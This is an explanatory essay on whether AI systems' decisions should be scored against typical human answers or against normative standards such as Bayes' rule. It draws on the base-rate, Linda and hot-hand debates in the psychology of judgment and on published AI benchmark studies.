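# Should AI decisions be judged by typical human behavior or by normative standards?

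## What does it mean to score a decision against people or against a norm?

One way to judge an AI system's decisions is to give a sample of people the same questions and compute a human-match score, which measures how closely the system's responses resemble theirs, errors included. The alternative is to compute a normative score by comparing the responses with a normative standard. A normative standard is a rule for what a decision ought to be, whether or not people follow it, such as the laws of probability or a legal duty. Psychologists and economists spent decades comparing human decisions with such rules before anyone tried it on AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

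The choice matters because people often violate the norm, so the same system can score well against one and badly against the other. A short problem about taxis illustrates this.

### The taxi problem

A taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that the witness names each color correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was blue?

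Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the textbook answer. A report of "Blue" can come about in two ways:

- The cab was Blue and the witness got it right: 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12.
- The cab was Green and the witness got it wrong: 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17.

The answer is the share of "Blue" reports that come from Blue cabs:

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

So the cab was probably Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. There are so many Green cabs that the witness would mistake a Green cab for a Blue one more often than correctly identify a Blue one.

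Few people answer 41%. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, reported that the median answer and the most common answer are both typically 80%, which is the witness's reliability. The share of Blue cabs in the city (the base rate) seems to have no effect. But people can use the base rate, since almost everyone answered 15% when the researchers left the witness out of the story.

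In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) used a version with the colors swapped. Most people in her study were applicants to the Hebrew University who worked on the problems during their entrance exams, so they presumably tried hard. On this problem, 36% answered exactly 80%, and only about 10% gave an answer near 41%.

Suppose one AI model gives the Bayesian answer, 41%, and another gives the median human answer, 80%. If the normative score is the distance from the Bayesian answer, the first model is perfect and the second is off by 39 points. If the human-match score is the distance from the median human answer, those results are reversed. A third model that answered 60% would come first on neither score.

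People's answers can also change when the Bayesian answer does not. Tversky and Kahneman reworded the problem so that the two companies were about the same size but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the median answer fell to 60%, apparently because people now thought the Green drivers were careless and saw a reason to use the 85% figure. A human-match score therefore always depends on how the problem is worded and which people answer it. The normative score is also open to question, since some psychologists dispute that 41% is the only defensible answer.

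### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry separates three kinds of theory that people tend to confuse when discussing good judgment. A normative theory sets the standard for evaluating a judgment. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the judgments people actually make. A prescriptive theory recommends ways for real reasoners to do better, given their particular abilities.

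The entry's example is arithmetic. Peano's axioms define the natural numbers and are the normative standard for adding them, but they are no guide to teaching addition. A good course for children differs from a good course for adults, although 7 + 5 is 12 in both.

In the taxi problem, Bayes' rule is the normative standard. A descriptive account is that people repeat the witness's reliability as their answer. A prescriptive suggestion would be to restate the problem in whole numbers. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs Blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Green cabs Blue, so 12 of the 29 "Blue" reports would be right. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on rationality cites Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 work on such frequency formats as one way to improve people's reasoning.

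An AI system might have to supply any of these. A lawyer predicting what a jury will conclude needs the descriptive answer, while a judge deciding how far to trust the witness needs the normative one. A computer does not necessarily give the normative answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry notes that whether AI outputs respect logic, probability and decision theory is an empirical question.

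### Three uses of human data

Evaluations of AI often include human answers, but the purpose of those answers is not always clear. Tversky and Kahneman describe a survey that helps clarify it. Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. The right answer is about 2%, assuming that the test catches every real case. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half answered 95%.

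An evaluator could do three quite different things with these responses:

- **Use them as a mark to beat.** The human baseline is 11 out of 60, or 18%, and a model that gets such questions right more often than that has beaten it.
- **Use them as a pattern to copy.** A good model now answers 95% about half the time and 2% only now and then. A model that always answers 2% does badly.
- **Use them as the source of the correct label.** If the most common human answer becomes the answer key, 95% is "correct" and the model that answers 2% loses the point.

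A claim that a model "performs like humans" could rest on any of the three.

The most familiar way to score a decision against people is to treat human performance as a mark to beat, but that mark depends on who the people are and how they are tested. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, tested 20 models that answer questions about images, and gave people the same 960 questions under different viewing conditions. Thirteen of the models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The researchers also reviewed 101 reports that introduce tests of this type and found that 52 gave no human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with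 the same instructions and tools as the AI.

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish "human-level" systems, which match or exceed human accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which share people's uncertainties, disagreements and typical errors. They argue that human-like systems are useful because users can more easily predict a system that reasons as they do, and because researchers can use such systems to simulate human participants. But they accept that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive where a normative standard exists, as in proving theorems.

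Labels cause the most confusion because an answer key looks like a normative standard even when it is only somebody's opinion. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to redo questions from nine published benchmarks on subjects such as morality, irony and social support. On average, people agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time, but on the social support questions they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. One benchmark labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A label for tone seems to be right only if it matches how people hear the sentence. The Harvard question is different because its most common answer is wrong however many doctors give it.

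With moral questions, it is harder to tell whether a decision is being scored against people or against a norm. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a 2021 model, on a large collection of people's moral judgments. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they defended the model as descriptive, saying it reflects the fact that people think abandoning babies is bad, which is a different claim from "abandoning babies is bad". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that this conflates descriptive and normative ethics, because a moral judgment is already a statement about how things ought to be. The reply seems right about Delphi's output, since a user who asks whether an act is wrong gets a verdict rather than a report of what people think. Delphi's training data could support such a report, but the verdict needs a further argument that those people are right.

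### What people approve of and what they do

"What people do" is ambiguous, because people break rules they approve of. A social norm is a rule of conduct that a group approves and expects, and it can differ considerably from the group's typical behavior.

Drivers sometimes do things they believe others would disapprove of. Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 licensed US drivers for the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*. About 98% believed that people important to them would disapprove of driving while drowsy, but 20% had done it in the past 30 days. Between 85% and 98% expected disapproval for distracted driving, depending on the kind, but 38% had read a text or email at the wheel and 28% had sent one.

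The 38% includes any driver who read even one message in a month, so these figures do not show that most driving is distracted or drowsy. They do show that a model could predict the norm almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about what drivers do. A traffic simulation in which nobody looks at a phone would miss a real cause of crashes, but an automated driver should not look away from the road as often as people do.

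Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured only norms, not behavior, in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They asked 555 American participants to rate how appropriate actions such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church are, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers treated the average rating of each scenario as the correct answer and compared the model's accuracy with each participant's. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the participants did.

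The result is impressive, but the comparison was slightly uneven because the model was prompted to estimate the average rating, whereas participants gave their own. Strimling and colleagues argue that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are estimating the shared norm. If so, the comparison is fair. But if some people simply disagree with the majority about reading in church, their disagreement counts as inaccuracy. The experiment also didn't measure how often people read in church.

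A social norm is also not necessarily a normative standard in the sense used here, because it only reflects what a group approves of. In the driving survey, respondents disapproved of speeding less than any other unsafe behavior, but that does not make speeding safe or legal.

### Base models and post-training

Developers start a language model by training a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. People wrote most of that text, so this training already works like a human-match score, because the model improves by getting closer to what a writer would have put next. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe one consequence in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if the answer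 was 29, probably because "30" appears more often in ordinary writing.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model through post-training. They may train it on examples of instructions and good replies, on people's ratings of its answers, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. These methods reward something other than likely text, such as a reply that a rater prefers or a correct result. Post-training does not always bring a model closer to normative standards, however. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) cites an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues in which training on instructions and human feedback introduced or strengthened biases known from human psychology, while improving overall performance. Any statement about how "a language model" decides should therefore specify the model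 and its stage of training.

### Errors that people do not make

So far, the wrong answer to the taxi problem has been the one people usually give, but models can be wrong in other ways. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave an early language model 12 classic problems and recorded whether each answer was correct and whether a person might plausibly have given it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi applied this scheme to seven models on 12 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and also looked at the models' stated reasoning.

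| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | Right, with sound reasoning | The documented human bias |
| **Not human-like** | Right, with faulty reasoning | Any other error, including sound reasoning followed by the wrong final answer |

In the taxi problem, an answer of 41% reached by the calculation above goes in the top left cell, and an answer of 80% goes in the top right. If a model reached 41% through two arithmetic errors that cancelled out, its answer would go in the bottom left.

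"Human-like" here includes every correct and well-reasoned answer, even those that few people manage, so it is not the same as a human-match score. GPT-4 had the highest share of human-like responses of the seven models, at 73.3%, but nearly all of those were correct and well reasoned, and only 4.2% of its responses showed a human bias.

For all seven models, most wrong answers fell in the bottom right cell. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but the category is still useful. The best example of it comes from Binz and Schulz. GPT-3 got their taxi problem approximately right, but when they asked for the probability that the cab was *black*, in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, it answered 20%. Even someone who ignored base rates completely would know that the city has no black cabs.

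An answer like that has no obvious use, because it is both bad advice and a bad prediction of what a person would say. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't show this problem, because it counts "80% Blue" and "20% black" as equally wrong.

Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training data included the famous problems they gave it, which would cast doubt on its correct answers. Its answers to slightly changed versions supported this suspicion. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose A and 4. When the researchers listed the same cards in a different order, GPT-3 chose A and K, which is neither the right answer nor the usual mistake.

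Finally, unfamiliar errors are harder to guard against. Psychologists have catalogued human errors, and we can often predict where they will occur. In the image tests by Kang and colleagues, the questions that people missed and strong models got right came mostly from three of the ten benchmarks, and many may have involved details too small to make out on the screen. A designer can fix that by letting people zoom in. The models' errors were spread across many kinds of question, so a human checker could not focus on just one kind.

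## When is a departure from the textbook answer an error?

The taxi problem is one of many experiments in which most people's answers differ from the one that probability theory gives. Tversky and Kahneman, who designed many of these experiments, explained the difference by heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes produce predictable errors. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many of these supposed errors are not errors, because the researchers used the wrong standard or applied a sound one carelessly. Anyone who gives these problems to a language model and scores its responses against the original answers is taking a side in this dispute, even if they don't realize it.

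### The Linda problem

The best-known example comes from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined antinuclear demonstrations. The participants then judged which of two statements about her was more probable.

- Linda is a bank teller.
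- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

In the Linda problem, 85% of 142 participants chose the feminist bank teller. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) compares this result with several later versions of the task.

Probability theory rules this answer out, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Suppose that 5% of women who fit the description are bank tellers, and that 90% of those bank tellers are feminists. The chance that Linda is both is then 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. In general:

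P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist, given teller)

The last term cannot be more than 1, so the probability that Linda is a feminist bank teller cannot be more than the probability that she is a bank teller. This is the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people break it because they judge probability by how well Linda matches each description, and she matches the feminist bank teller better. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

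### Can a single case have a probability?

One of Gigerenzer's objections is that the conjunction rule may not apply to Linda. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, but Linda is one person, and she either works as a bank teller or she doesn't. The mathematician Richard von Mises wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". Gigerenzer pointed out that frequentism dominated statistics departments, and that by Tversky and Kahneman's standard some of the century's most distinguished statisticians would be biased.

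In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky called this position "normative agnosticism" and replied that most people readily follow the conjunction rule for single events, for example when judging whether someone is more likely to die within a week or within a year. Gigerenzer answered in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that a rule people follow in some cases is not necessarily binding in all of them. If a patient is on the verge of death, a sensible person might say that death within a week is more likely, taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after that week. But that person has answered a different question, because a patient who dies within the week has also died within the year.

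The philosopher Peter Vranas examines this objection carefully in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* (2000). He accepts that a long-run frequency cannot belong to one person. But he argues that people also have degrees of confidence in statements about one person, and that these can obey the laws of probability, whatever frequentists call them. Gigerenzer told Vranas that he had never meant to deny that such judgments have standards. His complaint was that researchers had assumed the standard without defending it.

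Vranas therefore sketches a defense that includes the Dutch book argument. This argument shows that someone whose confidence breaks the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose you are 30% confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller but only 20% confident that she is a bank teller. You should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if she is a feminist bank teller, and to sell for 20 cents a ticket that pays $1 if she is a bank teller. You are now 10 cents down. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. If she is a feminist bank teller, you collect $1 and owe $1. In both cases you stay 10 cents down. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, you lose another $1.

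A real person may never meet anyone who offers those bets, so Vranas treats the argument as relevant but not conclusive. He also cites a theorem by James Joyce that does not depend on betting. Given certain assumptions about how to measure accuracy, for any set of degrees of confidence that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate however the facts turn out.

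Gigerenzer's objection about single cases seems the weakest of his three. If no standard applied to single cases, we could not fault a doctor who was 90% confident that a patient would live and 90% confident that the same patient would die.

### What "probable" means in ordinary speech

The objection about content is stronger. Gigerenzer (2001), in *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*, describes a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that they had a 30–50% probability of developing a sexual problem on Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients develop one. Many patients thought he meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

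The wording of the Linda problem can mislead in a similar way. In everyday English, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and "and" can mean "and then", so "they married and had a baby" suggests a different order of events from "they had a baby and married". Listeners also expect speakers to tell them only what is relevant. If the experimenter wants a purely mathematical answer, the description of Linda is irrelevant, so a participant might reasonably decide that the question is about how well each option fits her.

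Some direct evidence supports this. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had people paraphrase the task for someone else. Those who answered the probability question mostly used words such as "plausible" and "conceivable", while those who estimated frequencies mostly used mathematical terms. Other studies suggest that 20–50% of participants take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the feminist movement. On that reading, the popular answer doesn't break any rule of probability. With the numbers above, 4.5% of women like Linda are feminist bank tellers and only 0.5% are bank tellers who aren't feminists.

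In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman considered whether participants had read "Linda is a bank teller" as implying that she was not a feminist. When participants rated the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% rated the feminist bank teller higher. That share fell to 57% when the other statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. In another version, 56% chose to bet a hypothetical $10 on the conjunction, although the other bet would win whenever theirs did. Misreading therefore seems to explain a good part of the original result, but more than half of the participants still favored the conjunction when the task made that misreading difficult.

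In a further reply, *Single-case probabilities and content-neutral norms*, Vranas (2001) distinguishes a norm that holds everywhere from a norm that someone applies without looking at the situation. The rule against murder holds everywhere, but we can't tell whether a person broke it until we know whether the killing was an accident. Similarly, the conjunction rule can apply to everyone's confidence about Linda even if a particular answer doesn't reveal that confidence. If every participant took "probable" to mean "plausible", their answers would not be evidence that they had broken the rule or that the rule doesn't hold.

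Vranas also denies that the description of Linda is useless. Some participants ranked a longer list of statements, and the description is clearly relevant to one of them, that she is active in the feminist movement. This argument works for the long list, but the 85% figure comes from people who chose between two options.

### Asking about frequencies

Researchers can avoid the word "probable" altogether. They can say that 100 people fit Linda's description, then ask how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer collected results from this and similar changes:

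| Task | Question about a single case | Question about frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Linda:** share who put the conjunction above "bank teller" | 83% and 91% in two experiments | 17% and 22% |
| **Positive disease test:** share who gave the Bayesian answer | 12% | 76% |
| **General knowledge:** own estimate of accuracy, against actual accuracy | 72% against 56% | 52% against 56% |

The Linda figures come from experiments by Fiedler with 44 and 23 people in each version. Cosmides and Tooby gave Stanford undergraduates the disease test problem that most Harvard doctors and students got wrong. In their frequency version, they presented the same rates as counts, such as 50 positive tests among every 1,000 healthy people, and stated that the test catches every case. When participants also marked the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of 100 squares, 23 out of 25 got the right answer.

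These effects are large, but they don't settle whether the original answers were errors. Gigerenzer interprets them as evidence that people treat single events and frequencies as different things, as a frequentist statistician does. Kahneman and Tversky interpret them as evidence that counting makes the right answer obvious, so people avoid a mistake they would otherwise make. Doing better with frequencies doesn't show that the original answers were correct, just as doing long division better with a pencil doesn't show that the answers we got in our heads were correct.

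Gigerenzer thought this explanation was empty because it only renamed the effect. He and Hoffrage had proposed a mechanism in which counts help because the Bayesian calculation then takes fewer steps. In the disease test, about 51 people in 1,000 test positive and one of them is sick, so the answer is 1 in 51. This is a better explanation, but it fits awkwardly with the claim that the original answers were not errors. If people do well with counts because the calculation is easier, they presumably do badly on the original version because they fail to work it out.

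Kahneman and Tversky also replied that judgments of frequency can be biased. In one of their 1983 experiments, people estimated how many words of a certain kind appear in four pages of a novel. The average estimate was 13.4 for seven-letter words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, even though every word of the first kind is also of the second. Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed that all frequency judgments are sound, and that his own models predict when they fail. He added that people have not contradicted themselves if they answer the two questions at different times, with other tasks in between. That is a fair defense of their consistency, but at least one of the averages must still be wrong about the four pages.

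More recent experiments remove the personality description. In a task by Fisk and Slattery (2005), a single player has two blue poker chips and eight red ones, and wins by drawing a blue one. The opposing team has two players, one with the same mix of chips and one with eight blue and two red, and both must draw blue to win. The single player's chance of winning is 20% and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, yet 29% of adults said the team would win. When the single player had a high chance of winning, 9% of adults said the team would win.

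*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports three studies that used problems about both chips and people. Adults who made more errors about chips also tended to make more about people. Neither the usual ambiguity of "probable" nor an irrelevant life story can explain a mistake about chips with stated numbers, so part of the Linda effect is probably a real failure of reasoning. But errors about chips are much rarer, so Gigerenzer's account could still explain much of the effect. Thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not about chips, so the two kinds of error may have partly different causes.

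The chip game also complicates one of Gigerenzer's favorite arguments. He cites Inhelder and Piaget, who showed children a box of wooden beads, most of them brown, and found that by age 8 a majority knew there were more wooden beads than brown ones. Fisk and Slattery's version for children used teddy bears and colored bricks, and 64% of 8- and 9-year-olds favored the team over a single player who was unlikely to win. Seeing that a box holds more beads than brown beads is apparently much easier than applying the same rule to two draws.

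### Assumptions behind the textbook answer

Gigerenzer's remaining objection is that a problem often has several statistical answers where researchers recognized only one. In the taxi problem, 41% is correct only if the witness was as accurate on the street as in the court's test. Birnbaum showed in 1983 that a witness who knows most cabs are Green may want stronger evidence before saying "Blue" than one who thinks the colors are equally common, which changes how often a report of "Blue" is wrong. According to Gigerenzer, defensible answers range from 20% to 80%, depending on what we assume about the witness.

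Gigerenzer makes a similar point about the Harvard problem. Doctors rarely test people at random, because patients usually come to them with symptoms. If a doctor starts from an even chance of disease, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95, which is the popular answer. But the doctors were told to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms, so it's hard to justify starting from an even chance when the disease affects one person in a thousand.

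The way experimenters present sampling can also matter. Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches that they said were picked at random from those of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but which they had in fact made up. People's estimates of the probability that each sketch described an engineer hardly changed when the two numbers were swapped. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues let participants draw the sketches blindly from an urn, the participants' answers were closer to those given by Bayes' rule than to those expected if they had ignored the base rate.

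A base rate may be out of date. Gigerenzer imagines a parent in a jungle who must let a child either swim in the river or climb trees. In the past 100 years a crocodile has killed one child and falls from trees have killed a dozen, but yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbor's child. The river still looks safer after adding that death to the tally, but a sensible parent would keep the child out of the water because crocodiles may have moved in.

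But the parent's decision is consistent with the laws of probability, because a Bayesian who gave some weight to the possibility that the river has changed would decide the same way. Vranas answers the whole objection in roughly this way. He agrees that anyone who applies a statistical rule must check its assumptions, but says that people who reach different answers from different assumptions may still accept the same norms. Even a real disagreement among statisticians would not show that there is no right answer, just as a dispute about whether black holes exist does not show that the question has no answer.

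Overconfidence is a harder case. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right 90% of the time when they are 90% sure. To test this, experimenters often picked misleading questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther south (New York is, though Rome is warmer). Gigerenzer cites an analysis by Juslin and colleagues of 130 studies, in which overconfidence disappeared across the 35 that chose questions at random. Vranas replies that a patient would still prefer a calibrated surgeon to one who is overconfident only about deceptive cases. That is a good reason to want calibration, but trick questions still aren't a good way to measure how well calibrated people usually are.

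Vranas concludes that researchers should justify their norms instead of assuming them, and that most of the norms will survive. This seems right, but anyone marking a particular answer needs to know whether the norm they are applying is one that survives.

### The hot hand

Researchers can also make a mathematical mistake when they work out the norm. Many basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared players' success after a run of hits with their success after a run of misses. They found no reliable difference and concluded that the belief was a fallacy.

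The comparison assumes that a player with no hot hand would, on average, show equal success rates after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this is false. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. There are eight equally likely sequences, and for each one we can work out what share of the flips that come right after a head are also heads:

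| Sequence | Flips that come right after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | undefined |
| TTH | 0 | – | undefined |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Two sequences drop out because they have no flip after a head. The average share in the other six is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Most people, including most statisticians, would expect 1/2.

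If we pool all the sequences, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads, as we would expect from a fair coin. But averaging by sequence gives HHH, which has two such flips, the same weight as THT, which has one. Heads that follow heads tend to bunch together in a few sequences, so they count for less. By symmetry, the average share of heads after *tails* is 7/12. A researcher who computes both shares for each sequence and then averages each share across sequences will find that a fair coin seems less likely to land heads after a head than after a tail.

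The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. For someone who makes half of 100 shots, it lowers the expected difference between the success rate after three hits and the success rate after three misses by about 8 percentage points. Finding no difference in a player's shots is therefore evidence for a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the 1985 shooting experiment for this bias, the average difference rose from about 3 percentage points to more than 10.

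For about 30 years, the textbook answer was that fans were irrational, based on an experiment whose data, properly analyzed, supported their belief. The correction removes the main reason for calling their belief in the effect a fallacy, though they may well exaggerate its size. It doesn't depend on Gigerenzer's arguments about single cases and conversation, since everybody involved accepted the same laws of probability.

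### Where the dispute stands

In his retrospective *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that the two sides disagree primarily about what counts as good reasoning, and only secondarily about how much of it people do. He rejects the suggestion, made by some philosophers, that the sides barely disagree and differ only in whether they emphasize people's failures or successes in reasoning. In his view, reasoning should be judged more by whether it succeeds in its environment (correspondence) than by whether it is internally consistent (coherence).

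He supports this with a search for evidence that incoherence harms people. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader could in theory charge them repeatedly to swap one for the next. With Arkes and Hertwig, Gigerenzer found more than 100 studies that reported such circular preferences, but no evidence that anyone had lost money this way. They also searched more than 1,000 articles on violations of the conjunction rule and other biases, with the same result. These findings challenge the idea that incoherence does serious harm. But psychologists who test people on the Linda problem seldom track their income or health afterwards, so the harm could exist without appearing in these articles.

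Gigerenzer's own teaching also suggests that the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric implies. He has taught about 1,000 gynecologists, of whom about 80% could not work out from basic statistics how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. After an hour's lesson using counts, almost all of them could. Such a lesson makes sense only if the question has a right answer that the doctors had been missing. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether the fault lies in people's minds or in how others present the numbers, and whether incoherence is bad in itself when it does no harm.

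Hahn's review article *Human Rationality* (2026) argues that even purely descriptive research on rationality needs norms. In the Linda problem, for example, nobody would have thought to compare "bank teller" with "bank teller and active feminist" without the conjunction rule. But Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, says that many questions seem to call for rational standards that existing theories don't supply adequately, if at all.

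### Reusing the tasks as an answer key

An evaluator who copies one of these tasks also copies its assumptions. In the Linda problem, a model that picks "feminist bank teller" as more likely may have broken the conjunction rule, or it may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". The evaluator can't tell which from the answer alone. The result is much easier to interpret if the evaluator asks for the probability of each statement and adds "whether or not she is a feminist" to the shorter one. If the model then gives 30% for the conjunction and 20% for "bank teller", it is fair to mark it wrong.

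The taxi problem needs to specify that the witness was as accurate for each color on the night of the accident as in the court's test. Otherwise, a model that answers 60% and explains its assumptions about the witness could be reasoning better than one that recites the textbook answer of 41%. The card puzzle that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 has a similar weakness. As Gigerenzer notes, Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that a Bayesian analysis can favor card choices that researchers had called fallacies for decades.

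Evaluators also need to check the answer key, as with the hot hand. A key that marks "the hot hand is an illusion" as correct would penalize a model for an answer based on the newer result, and rewording the question wouldn't fix that. Evaluators can catch some errors in the key by listing every possible case, as in the table of coin flips, or by simulating the task many times.

We can measure how closely a model matches people without deciding who is right, because knowing that 85% of participants chose the conjunction is useful for prediction whatever the reason. But the wording matters, as with the taxi problem. A model that chose the conjunction 85% of the time would match people well on the original question and very badly on the version about 100 women, where only about a fifth of people choose it.

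## Do human limits change the standard, and do they excuse a machine?

Gigerenzer's objections concern particular tasks, so an experimenter can address many of them by rewording a question or correcting an answer key. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made a far more general argument, that no experiment could show that people are irrational because the norms of reasoning come from human intuition. If he was right, a model that reproduced people's settled way of reasoning would meet the normative standard.

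### Cohen's argument

Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, set out the argument before attacking it. It runs roughly as follows:

- To call an answer a fallacy, an experimenter needs a rule that the answer breaks, such as Bayes' rule.
- The rule needs support of its own. For Cohen, this comes from our intuitions about which inferences are sound, once somebody has arranged them into a system.
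- If people's reasoning departs from the rule, they therefore just have different intuitions from logicians and statisticians, and experimenters "risk imputing fallacies where none exist".

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, which is what the speaker actually says. A fluent speaker who garbles a sentence when tired still knows the grammar, and Cohen thought that someone who makes a reasoning error likewise still has a sound underlying competence.

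The claim about intuition is plausible. Suppose someone accepts that the path will be icy if it snows, and that it is snowing, but doubts that the path will be icy. We seem to have nothing to offer them except other inferences that they already find compelling. The general method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, is to adjust our rules and our judgments about cases until they fit together.

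But the conclusion about experiments doesn't follow. Reflective equilibrium concerns the judgments people keep after reflection, while most experiments record their first answers. Someone who picks "feminist bank teller" will usually also agree that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Their intuitions conflict, and the first answer doesn't show which one they would give up.

Schurz and Hertwig think the problem starts earlier, because circular reasoning can support any belief. Most of us expect past patterns to continue, and we defend this habit by pointing out that it has worked so far. But someone who expects past patterns to break can defend their habit too. Their predictions have nearly always failed, so by their own rule they should expect to succeed from now on. Both sets of beliefs are coherent, so Schurz and Hertwig propose choosing between them by their success in the world.

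Cohen's appeal to slips of performance is easier to test. If wrong answers were momentary lapses, a person who went wrong on one task would be no more likely to go wrong on the next. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students several reasoning tasks and found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between scores on different tasks. Some people go wrong fairly consistently, which random lapses can't explain.

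### Whose answers count?

Some laypeople give the textbook answer to almost every disputed problem, so anyone who appeals to human intuition has to specify whose. To find out who these people were, Stanovich and West gave the Linda problem to 150 students, and 121 ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". Those 121 scored 82 points lower on average than the other 29 on the SAT, the US college admissions test. In a version of the card puzzle, the 17 students who chose the right cards averaged 1,270 on the SAT, and the 197 who did not averaged 1,187.

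They based their argument on Slovic and Tversky's 1974 proposal that the better people understand a sound norm, the more willing they are to accept it. More capable students presumably understand the tasks better. If these students tend to give the textbook answer, that is evidence that the textbook's norm is right, and if they tend to give a different answer, that is a reason to doubt it.

This seems better than letting the majority decide, and it doesn't always favor the experts. Slovic and Tversky tested an axiom of utility theory under which people should ignore any circumstance in which their options would turn out the same. Participants read an argument for the axiom and one against it, and found the one against it at least as convincing.

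On the taxi problem, however, students who gave answers above 70%, close to the witness's reliability, had higher test scores than those whose answers Stanovich and West classed as Bayesian. The same happened with a version of the disease test problem. By their own principle, this counts against the textbook answer, and they took it as a possible sign that psychologists were applying the wrong norm. But they classed any answer to the taxi problem between 30% and 70% as Bayesian, so a student who had no idea and wrote 50% would have counted too. The result is weak evidence against Bayes' rule, and it suggests that test scores are a poor way to settle such disputes.

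The correlations are also modest. The British Psychological Society's *What Intelligence Tests Miss* puts them at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for tasks on probability and scientific reasoning. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people. *Understanding the Relationship Between Rationality and Intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) treats it as an open question whether the two are distinct. If they are not, the SAT can hardly count as independent evidence, because it rewards much the same abstract reasoning as the disputed tasks.

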